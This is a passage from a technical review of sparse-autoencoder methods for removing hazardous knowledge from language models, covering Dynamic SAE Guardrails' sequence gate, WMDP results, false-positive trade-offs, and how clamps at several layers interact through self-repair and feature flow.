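DSG first scores each feature by its average squared value, once over the forget set's tokens and once over the retain set's. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of forget tokens with the value 5, and on 0.1% of retain tokens with the value 2. Its forget score is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, its retain score is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, and the ratio is 125. Counting firings alone would give a ratio of 20, so squaring raises the ratio for features that fire more strongly on forget tokens than on retain tokens. For hazardous biology, DSG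 keeps the features with the top 5% of ratios, then selects the 20 with the highest forget scores.

The gate then uses one number for each input:

ρ = the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires

Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold τ to the 95th percentile of ρ across the texts in the retain set, so about 5% of those texts exceed it. If an input's ρ is above τ, DSG sets all the selected features to a fixed negative value on every token, whether or not they fire there. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. With 20 perpendicular decoder directions of length 1 and a clamp value of −500, the clamp shifts the activation by 500 × √20, or about 2,240, even at a token where none of the features fire.

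The squared values come with a justification from Fisher information, which measures how sharply data constrain a parameter. Treat the autoencoder's reconstruction as a prediction of the activation, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of its D dimensions. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to feature i's decoder direction is zᵢ × (residual)/σ². Averaging its squared length gives

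Fisher information = (D/σ²) × average of zᵢ²

A second argument links this to the feature's effect on the output. Suppose changing the feature by an amount a moves the output by a·u, again with Gaussian noise. Then the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the output distributions before and after zeroing the feature is zᵢ²‖u‖²/(2σ²). The sensitivity ‖u‖ is the same on both datasets, so it cancels in the ratio of forget score to retain score.

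It doesn't cancel when DSG ranks different features by their forget scores. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that ranking features by activation size may not rank them by causal influence, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that activation-based rankings predict the effects of zeroing poorly. The argument also applies to zeroing, whereas DSG clamps to −500. Clamping changes zᵢ² to (zᵢ + 500)², so a token where the feature has the value 4 counts only 1.6% more than one where it has the value 0. The selection method is therefore a reasonable way to find features that indicate a text's topic, but it gives little information about which directions to push.

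The best configuration on WMDP's cybersecurity questions used 30 features and a clamp value of −500. The unedited model scores 100% by construction. MT-Bench measures conversation quality, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| | WMDP-cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100.00% | 100.00% | 7.36 |
| RMU | 88.00% | 99.19% | 7.28 |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 52.73% | 99.19% | 7.39 |
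| DSG | 26.74% | 99.73% | 7.66 |

The MMLU scores in this table move in steps of about 0.27 points, which implies roughly 370 questions. DSG gets one of them wrong and the older clamp gets three wrong, so the methods differ mainly in how much they forget. This is partly because Muhamed and colleagues chose the setting for each method that forgot the most while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. On the biology questions, DSG kept WMDP accuracy below 40% and preserved MMLU even with 20% of the original forget and retain data.

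They also fine-tuned copies of the model on news articles and on the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove part of that material using 20 features at layer 3. On a 100-point scale, knowledge of the articles targeted for removal fell from 29.51 to 0.44, while knowledge of the retained articles fell from 26.78 to 25.65. Knowledge of the targeted material from the books fell from 33.90 to 1.79. In both cases, the ability to reproduce passages word for word fell by only about 44%.

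### How much the gate contributes

The methods in the table differ in their features, number of features and gate, so an ablation on the biology questions is more informative. Muhamed and colleagues compared DSG with a version that uses the same feature selection but clamps wherever a selected feature fires, at strengths from 10 to 500. Without the sequence gate, clamps stronger than −100 removed the knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy. DSG kept MMLU accuracy above 99% and removed the knowledge at least as well.

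In a test without the sequence gate, choosing features by squared activation rather than by how often they fire lowered WMDP-bio accuracy by 8% on average, with similar MMLU accuracy. So the gate seems to account for most of the improvement in retention, and the selection method for some of the improvement in forgetting.

A remaining confound is that turning on the sequence gate also extends the clamp from the tokens where a feature fires to every token in a flagged text. This could explain why forgetting is no weaker even though the gate leaves some texts unclamped. A run that combines the sequence gate with clamping only on firing tokens would separate the two effects.

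Clamp strength matters little once the gate is in place. With 10 to 20 features, most of the forgetting has already happened at −25, and results barely change between −100 and −500. This would be expected if the clamp ruins every answer it touches, because a stronger clamp then wouldn't change the score. The scores would then depend on the gate's errors, and the cybersecurity results give a rough estimate of them. If accuracy falls to 25% on flagged questions and stays at 100% on missed ones, an overall accuracy of 26.74% means that the gate misses about 2.3% of hazardous questions. On MMLU, one wrong answer in 370 suggests a false-positive rate well below 1%, although the threshold is meant to give 5% on the retain set.

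Some of the retention results are better than this account can explain. On the Harry Potter benchmark, retained knowledge rose from 35.28 to 37.10. If a closed gate leaves the model unchanged, the whole rise must come from retained questions that the gate flagged by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 5%, scores on those questions would have to rise by about 36 points on average, even though the clamp is supposed to ruin the model's answers. The MT-Bench score also rose by 0.30, against a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs.

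One possible explanation is that the edited model runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction even when the gate is closed. Muhamed and colleagues describe a version for use during fine-tuning that passes the reconstruction to later layers. If the edited model also runs on the reconstruction when the gate is closed, their retention scores measure the reconstruction's effect as well as the gate's mistakes.

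### False positives and misses

A false positive applies the full clamp to harmless text, and a miss leaves the unwanted behaviour unchanged. Token gates and sequence gates distribute these errors very differently.

A sequence gate can wrongly alter fewer harmless passages than a token gate while editing many more tokens in each. For example, across 1,000 harmless passages of 200 tokens each, a token gate that opens by mistake on one token in 1,000, independently each time, clamps about 200 tokens in roughly 181 passages. A sequence gate with a 5% false-positive rate flags 50 passages, but a DSG-style clamp then edits all 10,000 of their tokens.

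Exam averages understate this damage. Suppose the model answers 60% of harmless questions correctly without the clamp and 25% with it. If the gate wrongly flags 5% of these questions, the average score falls by only 1.75 points. Now suppose that one request in 1,000 is hazardous and the gate misses 2% of those. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 98 of the 100 hazardous ones and wrongly flags 4,995 harmless ones, so about 51 people get a degraded answer for each hazardous request caught. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the number would be about three.

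How much suppressing features damages an answer depends on the prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) includes a small test on Qwen3-1.7B that suppressed pairs of features with a coefficient of −500 while the model answered ordinary requests. Recipes and tyre instructions mostly stayed readable, but every pair broke the explanation of how an engine works. Across all prompts, vocabulary diversity fell to 56% of its normal level, and only 11.1% of outputs passed a check for repetition and variety. That check is too harsh on recipes and instructions, which normally repeat phrases in their lists. A standard detector of degenerate text flagged only 4.2% of the same outputs, so a developer relying on it would have missed most of the damage.

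The two gates also miss hazardous text in different ways. If a token gate's features fire on only a tenth of a hazardous passage, the clamp still reaches those tokens. A sequence gate clamps either the whole passage or none of it, and because ρ is an average, harmless padding can bring a hazardous passage below the threshold. Suppose selected features fire on 20 of the 50 tokens in a question, so that ρ = 40%. Adding 950 tokens of harmless text with 10 stray firings lowers ρ to 3%, which is below a threshold of 5%, but a token gate would still trigger on the same 20 tokens.

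Short prompts have the opposite problem. Suppose the selected features fire on 2% of harmless tokens, firings are independent, and the threshold is 5%. A prompt of 20 tokens exceeds the threshold with two firings, which happens about 6% of the time. A text of 1,000 tokens would need 51, which almost never happens. A threshold set on long articles can therefore produce many more false positives on short questions.

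Muhamed and colleagues found that the raw number of firing tokens transfers worse between datasets than ρ does. They measured the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance between WikiText (their retain set) and MMLU was 0.38 with ρ and 0.88 with raw counts. The distance between WikiText and the biology questions was 0.90 with ρ and 0.41 with raw counts. Using ρ therefore makes the two harmless datasets look more alike and the hazardous one more distinct. But a distance of 0.38 still allows the false-positive rate on MMLU to be up to 38 percentage points higher than on WikiText. Judging by the exam results, the actual gap is evidently smaller, but the 5% target doesn't limit false positives on other kinds of harmless text.

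They also state that DSG always covers at least as much of the forget set as a token-gated clamp does, with equivalent side effects. Their proof requires that no forget-set text has a ρ between zero and the threshold. The padded question breaks this condition, and they note in the appendix that gating can then reduce coverage of the forget set too. The proof is also based on how many texts each method edits, not how strongly it edits them, so it leaves out the main disadvantage of the sequence gate.

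The threshold needs tuning to the features as well. In one test, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching Neuronpedia for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity", without using forget or retain data. The best threshold was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. They found these values by trying a range of thresholds, so a developer without test questions would not have known which to use.

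### Gated suppression in 2026

Any gate of this kind is limited by how specific its features are. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, measured this specificity for a narrow target, facts about individual fictional authors. They divided each feature's average activation on text about one author by its average on other text. For the five best features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the mean ratio was about 1.9. A method that subtracts these features in proportion to their activation would therefore change the model's activations on unrelated text about half as much as on the target text.

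They argue that training rewards an autoencoder for reproducing whatever varies most in the activations. At the fourth-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three main directions of background text carried about 329 times as much variance as the three main directions left in the forget text after removing the background. Giving such a small component its own feature would do little to improve the autoencoder's reconstruction.

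Zehavi and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls together the codes of paraphrases about one author and pushes them away from the codes of other text. This raised the ratio to 4.0, and to 24.5 in a version that reserves a separate block of features for the target. To remove the facts, they subtract a multiple of each selected feature's contribution where it fires, which rescales the feature rather than clamping it. With the new features, this was competitive with RMU, while with ordinary features it removed the facts only by making the model substantially less useful in general. Biology is a much broader topic than one author, so ordinary features probably separate it better, but a request to remove one particular pathogen might resemble the author case more closely.

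Weighting the features can also improve the gate. DSG counts a firing of any selected feature as equally good evidence, whereas the detector that Li and colleagues use to trigger "I don't know" answers gives each feature its own weight. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B, they report lower WMDP-cyber accuracy than RMU and three other fine-tuning methods, with MMLU within 1% of the original. They traced some of the remaining damage on retained questions to the detector, which had partly learned the response style of the forget examples in its training data instead of the forbidden facts.

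Their canned answer makes false positives less harmful, because a user who sees "I don't know" can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere, while a clamp may return gibberish or a confident wrong answer. If the gate already identifies hazardous requests reliably, it isn't clear what a clamp behind it adds for a company that controls the interface.

Some evidence supports zeroing features behind a gate, at least when the goal is refusal rather than forgetting. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a film producer asking how to hide the source of donations. It lets the unedited model begin its answer, uses gradients to find the features that most support that beginning, and zeroes those features at every token of a fresh answer. For the first few tokens, it also adds to features that are active in refusals, which is the opposite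 of what Refusal Clamp does. A separate gate checks the prompt and applies the edit only if the request appears dangerous. The features can come from any layer that has an autoencoder, so this is not a single-layer result.

On two Qwen3.5 base models, Ding and colleagues report far fewer harmful answers and many more coherent refusals than with earlier autoencoder methods. Some of those methods had seemed safe only because their output collapsed, and Refusal Clamp's gibberish raises the same concern. The edit alone largely preserved general ability, and the gate made the remaining side effects minimal. Because the features to zero depend on the prompt, each request that passes the gate needs an extra unedited run before the model answers.

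## Why strengths at different layers cannot be set separately

Nearly all the clamps described so far act at one layer. Researchers set their strengths by trying several values at that layer and keeping the one that removes the most for the least damage. If a developer combines clamps tuned separately at layers 7 and 12, the layer-12 clamp acts on activations that the layer-7 clamp has already changed, but its value was chosen using unedited activations. That value may now be far too strong, or, if the clamp is conditional, the condition that triggers it may never be met.

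### How an edit at one layer reaches another

Call the earlier layer A and the later layer B, and write F for everything that the layers between them add to a token's vector. F depends on the vector at A, so

x_B = x_A + F(x_A)

If an edit at A adds δd, where d is the feature's decoder direction, the vector at B changes by

δd + [F(x_A + δd) − F(x_A)]

The first term is the direct effect, which travels along the residual stream unchanged. The bracket is the indirect effect, which arises because the layers in between read an edited vector and so add something different. Where the bracket points against δd, those layers restore part of what the edit removed, and this is write-back. The bracket can also point the same way as δd, in which case the edit grows on its way to B. (Through attention, B's vector for one token also depends on edits to earlier tokens. The example below leaves this out.)

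B's encoder then computes its feature value from the changed vector, and B's edit depends on that value.

### A worked example

Suppose the autoencoders at layers A and B contain the same feature, with the same unit-length decoder direction d. Each encoder measures the amount of d in the vector through a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1. Both edits keep the reconstruction error. The amount of d is 6 at A, and without any edit it would also be 6 at B. The clamp value is −10 at both layers.

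At A, zeroing reduces the amount from 6 to 0, and either clamp sets it to −10. The table shows the amount after the second edit, which is made at B.

| Write-back between A and B | Zeroing | Unconditional clamp | Conditional clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| +8 | 0 | −12 | −2 |
| +13 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Without write-back, zeroing at A leaves nothing for B to remove. The unconditional clamp overshoots because B's encoder outputs 0 for an amount of −10, so the clamp, which adds c − z, subtracts another 10. The conditional clamp applies at B only if the feature fires there. It doesn't, so the amount stays at −10.

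If the layers in between add back 8, the clamped amount rises from −10 to −2. This is still below the threshold, so the unconditional clamp subtracts 10 again and the conditional clamp again does nothing. If they add back 13, the amount rises to 3 and the feature fires at B. Then c − z is −13, and both clamps bring the amount to −10.

Zeroing a feature again at a later layer removes only what has come back since the previous edit. Unconditional negative clamps add up, since each one lowers the amount further from where the last one left it, unless write-back is strong enough to make the feature fire again. A second conditional clamp has no effect while the first holds the amount below B's threshold.

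Rescaling behaves much like a conditional clamp. A coefficient of −5/3 changes 6 to −10 at A, and the amounts after B are −10, −2 and −5. The −5 is smaller in magnitude because rescaling multiplies only the 3 that is present.

Zeroing is not always self-limiting. An amount between 0 and 1 is below the threshold, so zeroing leaves it in place. If the intermediate layers amplify the removal, the amount at B becomes negative, and zeroing cannot correct it. Zeroing is also self-limiting only when B's encoder reads the edited activations. If a developer recorded feature values in an unedited run and subtracted them at both layers, zeroing would remove 6 twice and leave −6.

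Whether the clamp at B turns on can also depend on the clamp at A. If a second sequence gate like the one in Dynamic SAE Guardrails counted firings at B after the clamp at A, the count would be low and the clamp at B would usually stay off. If a single count on the unedited text turned on both clamps, their effects would combine on every token of a flagged passage.

### Strengthening the first clamp can weaken the pair

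The table uses the same write-back for every rule, although either clamp removes 16 at A and zeroing removes only 6. It is more realistic for write-back to grow with the edit. In the next table, the intermediate layers are assumed to return half of what the edit at A removed. B's clamp value stays at −10 and A's varies.

| Clamp value at A | Amount reaching B | After B, unconditional | After B, conditional |
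|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −10 | −10 |
| −3 | 1.5 | −10 | −10 |
| −5 | 0.5 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| −10 | −2 | −12 | −2 |
| −20 | −7 | −17 | −7 |

With conditional clamps, changing A's clamp value from −3 to −5 raises the final amount from −10 to 0.5, because the stronger first clamp keeps the amount just below B's threshold and B's clamp never applies. A's clamp value would have to reach −26 before the two clamps together made the final amount as low as B's clamp does alone. Every layer after B reads the final amount, but it doesn't capture the whole effect on the output, because layers between A and B also act on the clamped amount.

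The differences grow when a researcher edits many layers, as in cumulative interventions. Without write-back, unconditional clamps to −10 at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would bring a shared direction to −260. If the model instead restores half of the gap to 6 between edits, the amount after successive clamps is −10, −12, −13, −13.5, approaching −14. In general, if the model restores a share p of the gap each time, the limit is 6 − 10/p, which is −94 for p = 0.1. When half of the gap is restored, conditional clamps fire at every other layer, because the amount takes two steps to rise back above the threshold, and zeroing removes 3 at each layer after the first.

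These outcomes depend heavily on p, and nobody can choose p. It is a property of the model.

### Where write-back comes from

The idea comes from research on self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) with its output on a different prompt. They then compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output alone adds to that logit, and the total effect is how far the logit falls once later layers have responded.

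Later layers responded most strongly when a middle attention layer was removed, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer contributed 2 to the logit directly, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The restoration was partial at every layer past the thirteenth.

McGrath and colleagues observed two ways the model compensated for the loss of an attention layer. In some cases another attention layer contributed more, which they named the hydra effect. On one prompt, for example, layer 20 took over part of layer 18's role when they removed layer 18's output. The second involved late MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. These normally suppress the model's top answer, and they suppressed it less when the attention layer promoting it was removed.

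These mechanisms affect two-layer editing differently. Suppose a layer between A and B always subtracts a third of the amount of d that it reads. Without edits, 6 at A becomes 4 at B. Zeroing at A leaves 0 at B, so the amount at B falls by 4 rather than 6. That counts as self-repair of 2, even though the feature has not come back. After a clamp to −10 at A, the same layer adds about 3.3, which leaves −6.7 at B. Such a layer can shrink an edit but can never make the feature fire again at B. For the feature to fire again, something has to rebuild it from other information, as a backup does. The result in the third row of the first table therefore requires a backup or something like it.

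Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later found that the restoration varies greatly from token to token. They replaced the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, across a million tokens of ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but sometimes the model predicted the next token better without the head. A fixed pair of clamp values would therefore fall in different rows of the table on different tokens of the same text.

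Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect, possibly 30%, to normalization. Before each layer reads the residual stream, and again before the output, the model divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the remaining components end up slightly larger after the division than they otherwise would. Zeroing changed the length more than any other method they tried. They suggest that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states that no text produces, and that models may have no dedicated repair mechanism.

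A large clamp lengthens the vector. If a vector has length 100 and a clamp adds 500 in a perpendicular direction, the new length is about 510, and normalization shrinks the original content to about a fifth of its usual size. Every layer between A and B then receives a weaker representation of the text, so a strong clamp at A changes the input to B's encoder even for features unrelated to d.

Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgements and attribute much apparent repair to components that oppose a signal all along. They found a much smaller role for normalization, at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. They measured neurons and weight directions, not attention heads, which may explain the gap. In three of their four models, two neurons in different layers carried the verdict (in Gemma 2 9B, layers 28 and 33). Editing both moved the opposing components by more than either edit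 alone and, for small edits, by more than the two separate effects added together. They explain that when only one neuron is edited, the other still carries part of the signal. This is direct evidence that the effects of edits at two layers do not simply add, though it comes from neurons rather than autoencoder features.

They also found that the weights partly predict the size of the response. They measured how closely the edited neuron's output direction matches the weights through which each later component reads the residual stream. Across 81 components, this match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the response. A developer could use this measure to estimate which later components will respond most to an edit, but not whether they will oppose or reinforce it, because the measure has no sign.

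### Correction by the next layer

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, a layer's contribution tends to point against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions have equal length, the second removes about 20% of the first. Layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

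To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution from zero to double. The second layer's correction grew almost linearly with that contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the second layer often added something pointing in the same direction, which is write-back, mostly in early layers. They caution that removal puts the model into states it never reaches in normal use, and that ordinary self-repair may explain the result.

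Their second experiment connects closely to the two-layer formula. For a small edit, a layer's response is approximately δJd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's sensitivities to its input. The amount of d after the next layer then changes by

δ × (1 + dᵀJd)

The next layer cancels the edit completely if dᵀJd is −1, lets it through if dᵀJd is 0, and increases it by half if dᵀJd is 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of J, which is the only part that affects dᵀJd. In 50 cases where the next layer corrected the previous layer's contribution, they looked at the fifty directions along which that contribution was largest. These directions accounted for only a little over 15% of its variance. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the next layer fully cancelled the contribution along some directions and reinforced it along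 others. In 50 cases without correction, the eigenvalues clustered around 0.

If a feature were at the first value, a small clamp at A would be almost useless by the next layer. If it were at the second, every edit would be stronger than intended. Zeroing would take the amount from 6 to −3, and two unconditional clamps to −10 would leave it at −28. A decoder direction will usually mix many eigenvectors, so most features should lie between the two values. Nobody knows where a typical biology feature lies. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues listed as an open question whether a hydra effect exists for features, and none of these studies measures it. A researcher could measure it by clamping a feature at A and recording the raw score, before the threshold, of the matching feature at each later layer.

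Correction also weakens as edits get larger, starting once the previous layer's contribution exceeds twice its normal size. Ahmad and colleagues similarly saw responses level off outside the natural range. This makes unconditional stacking worse at high strengths, because the next layer corrects a smaller share of each edit. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this limit on correction is one reason steering with autoencoder features often needs values up to ten times the feature's maximum. The edit may have to exceed what the next layer can correct.

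The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, but other kinds of compensation could still occur there. In a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name, Ahmad and colleagues found seven attention heads that oppose the signal in proportion to its strength.

Models can also recover over the course of an answer, which is easy to mistake for write-back. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant topics by adding a feature's decoder direction on every token. In 3.8% of responses, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer, with the steering still on. Smaller models did so in less than 1% of responses. The first part of the answer becomes input for the rest, so this correction can occur even if no later layer restores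 anything, and a second clamp at B would not specifically prevent it.

### When the features do not match

In practice, the autoencoders at A and B have features with different directions. An edit of size δ along A's direction changes the raw score of B's feature by kδ, where k is the dot product of A's direction with B's encoder weights. If the encoder and decoder match within each layer, k is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. As before, we assume that both features read 6 without edits and that there is no write-back.

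Clamping A to −10 lowers B's score by 16k. With k = 0.5, the score falls to −2 and a conditional clamp at B does not activate. With k = 0.3, the score falls only to 1.2, so the clamp activates and pushes by 11.2. About 3.4 of that push lies along A's direction, which brings the value along that direction to −13.4. Conditional clamps therefore substitute for one another until k drops below about 0.31, after which they stack slightly. Unconditional clamps stack less as k falls and the directions separate. The value along A's direction ends at −20 with k = 1, −15 with k = 0.5 and −10 with k = 0. Zeroing both features can now overshoot too, leaving that value at −1.5 with k = 0.5.

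*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) lists pairs of features from adjacent layers with similarity scores from 0 to 0.586. In a pair that scored 0.458, the earlier feature's label is about "cant" and "cantonment", and the later one's is about "Cantonese". These examples don't show how common close matches are, but related features in adjacent layers can differ in both direction and topic.

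Partial overlap also matters within a layer. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, point out that a push along one feature's direction also shifts its neighbours in proportion to their cosine similarity. They found that features with many close neighbours needed smaller pushes to raise a model's refusal rate by a fixed amount, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. An edit at A that reaches many related features at B might also need a smaller push, but its effects would be harder to confine.

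One feature at A often corresponds to several narrower ones at B. Suppose it splits into two, each with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the original. A clamp to −10 at A lowers both scores by 11.2, so conditional clamps at B do not trigger. Unconditional clamps at B push by 10 along each of the two directions, which adds another −14 along the original direction and brings the component there to −24. With ten such features, it would reach −80. A conditional clamp at B is more useful when several features at A feed one at B, because clamping only one of them may leave enough input for B's feature to fire.

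Reconstruction error lets part of the concept past A's edit. If A's autoencoder captures only 4 of the 6, zeroing leaves the 2 in the error, which B's autoencoder may detect and remove. Zeroing at a second layer can therefore help even without write-back.

Second, B's reconstruction error contains A's negative push, because B's autoencoder cannot reproduce a negative amount of d. In the one-direction example, the error contains the whole −10. Keeping the error preserves the push, which is why unconditional clamps stack. Discarding the error at B would erase the push. Without write-back, the unconditional clamp would then end at −10, and the conditional clamp would end at 0 because its gate stays shut. Two groups using the same clamp values at the same layers could therefore get very different results if only one of them discards the error.

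### The right strength depends on depth

Even when only one layer is clamped, a value that suits one depth doesn't transfer to another. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests how well different methods can steer a model into answering in a chosen language. Its score combines the share of answers in the right language with their relevance. One method adds a vector that points from the average activation for one language to that for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a vector of length 1 at an early layer was enough for a score above 80%. Later layers needed longer vectors, and a length of 5 worked best around layer 20. That length badly damaged coherence at early layers but not at late ones.

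One likely reason is that the residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth. An edit of length 5 is a quarter the length of a vector of length 20, but only a twentieth the length of one of length 100. An early edit also passes through more layers, which can spread its effects.

Steering with autoencoder features worked best at layer 25 with a strength of 15. These were the deepest of the five layers and the highest of the three strengths tested, so the best setting may lie outside that range. The strength of 15 cannot be compared with the 5 above, because it is a length in the autoencoder's code rather than in the residual stream.

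The evidence on removing knowledge fits this pattern. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, they steered the 10, 50 or 100 features most associated with hazardous cybersecurity text and measured accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Accuracy fell most when they steered layer 3, and progressively less at deeper layers. But this comparison reports accuracy only on the hazardous questions. Given what strong early edits did in *CLaS-Bench*, some of layer 3's larger drop could be general damage. Each layer also had its own features, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from how well each autoencoder captures cybersecurity.

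Khan and colleagues steered one refusal-related feature at a time and looked for the smallest coefficient, up to 20, that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, 12% of features never reached that target at layer 20, and 27% never did at layer 22. In the 9B model, the share rose from 3% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36. The results changed little between layers in Llama 3.1 8B, where every feature reached the target at both layers tested, with an average coefficient of 6.1 at layer 15 and 6.7 at layer 23.

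These results come from positive coefficients, and suppression may behave differently. Khan and colleagues note that a coefficient of −20 on the features that failed at layer 36 substantially lowered refusals.

The best strength for each layer on its own is a poor guide to editing several layers together. The sweeps above suggest a smaller value at layer 3 than at layer 20, but a clamp at layer 3 also changes which strength works best at layer 20. It is safer to select the later features and tune their clamp with the earlier clamp switched on. *Conditional Co-Ablation* applies this logic to circuits by looking for backup components only after the main ones are removed. Choosing features at the later layer from an unedited run would miss such backups.

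Tuning all layers jointly soon becomes impossible as the number of layers grows. Testing five strengths at each of two layers takes 25 runs, but testing five at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Researchers therefore have to link the strengths, for instance by giving one shared strength to directions that line up across layers, as the CircuitSteer method does.

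## Removing a topic through linked features at many layers: the feature-flow experiment

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used one coefficient to rescale, rather than clamp, chains of related features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They believe they were the first to control a model's output with autoencoder features from different layers. Editing every layer from 0 up to a chosen layer removed a physics theme better than editing a single layer. However, the test used one theme and one prompt, and the multi-layer runs edited many more features.

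### How the links work

Within each layer, attention writes to the residual stream, then an MLP does. A feature that fires after layer L may have been in the stream already, or attention or the MLP may have added it. To tell these cases apart, Laptev and colleagues use autoencoders at four points: the residual stream before the layer, the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. Most of the autoencoders come from Gemma Scope and have about 16,000 features. The researchers trained the attention autoencoders themselves, because Gemma Scope's are trained on attention activations of length 2,048, which can't be compared with residual stream vectors of length 2,304.

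For a feature with decoder direction f after the layer, they compute the cosine similarity between f and every decoder direction at each of the three earlier points. All directions have length 1, so this is a dot product:

s = the largest value of f · d over all features at that point

The feature that gives this maximum is the match, or predecessor. The method uses the autoencoders' weights and needs no text. If the similarity is high for the earlier residual stream and low for attention and the MLP, the stream probably carried the feature forward. High similarity for the stream and one of the other two components suggests that the component modified an existing feature. If only attention or the MLP has a high similarity, the feature is probably new at this layer. If all three similarities are low, the method can't identify the feature's origin. The cutoffs for "high" and "low" differ by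 layer.

A flow graph repeats this step from layer to layer. Comparing distant layers directly works poorly because a concept's direction gradually changes across layers. If each link has a cosine similarity of 0.9 and each change is in a new direction, the similarity to the starting feature falls to 0.53 after six links and 0.35 after ten.

One of the graphs starts from a layer-24 feature for particle physics and the Standard Model. It contains one residual stream feature at each of the 26 layers, plus nine MLP features. From about layer 7 onwards, nearly all the labels concern particle physics. The earlier labels are mixed: the layer-6 feature is about detecting dark matter, the layer-2 feature about survey data, and the layer-0 feature about neglect or care in family relationships. Because some feature always has the highest similarity, a chain can continue through weak links to layer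 0 unless a researcher cuts it.

Rescaling the early part of such a graph could therefore affect unrelated subjects. In the graph for a feature about London, for example, the earlier layers mostly concern fashion. Laptev and colleagues use this to explain why another group got text about fashion shows when steering strongly with the London feature. Removing London through the same graph might suppress fashion too.

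### What happens when a feature loses its predecessor

Similar directions don't prove that one feature causes another. Laptev and colleagues tested the links on 13,106 active features at layers 6, 12 and 18, using random tokens from web text. For each feature, they removed its predecessor on the same token, ran the model again, and checked whether the feature still fired. They also measured the drop in its activation as 1 − new value / old value.

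The best match was informative. Choosing one of the five most similar features at random sharply reduced the share of targets that switched off.

Removing a predecessor from the residual stream, the MLP or attention lowered the target more when that predecessor was the only one active than when several were. Predecessors in the residual stream had the most influence overall. When a target had both a residual stream predecessor and one in the MLP or attention, removing the residual stream predecessor was about as likely to switch off the other predecessor as to switch off the target. This makes sense because attention and the MLP read the residual stream, so an edit there reaches the target both directly and through them. In most cases with several predecessors, the target switched off only when all of them were gone.

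The attention results are the least reliable. Few Gemma features had an active attention predecessor, while many features did in a parallel analysis of a Llama model. Laptev and colleagues suspect that they trained their own attention autoencoders poorly. Removing an MLP feature also occasionally made a new attention predecessor appear. The edit can't have caused this, because attention runs before the MLP within a layer, so some of the labels must reflect noise or a measurement error.

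In many cases, a target feature that had lost its predecessors was about as likely to stay active with no active match as to switch off. Cosine matching must therefore miss some of what activates these features.

Laptev and colleagues find further evidence of missed routes when they vary the rescaling coefficient r. As r falls below 1, the target's activation changes non-linearly. Suppose a target has the value 6, of which 4 comes from its predecessor and 2 from elsewhere, and its threshold is 1. Its raw score is then 2 + 4r. Halving the predecessor lowers the score to 4 and removing it lowers the score to 2, so the target still fires in both cases. It switches off only when r falls below −0.25, where the reversed predecessor cancels enough of the other input. If the predecessor supplied the whole 6, the target would switch off at r = 1/6.

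The targets that stay active at r = 0 are much better evidence for other routes than the curve, which is weak evidence on its own. Even with no other route, a target's value would fall in a straight line to its threshold and then drop to zero, and averaging many targets with different thresholds would give a curve.

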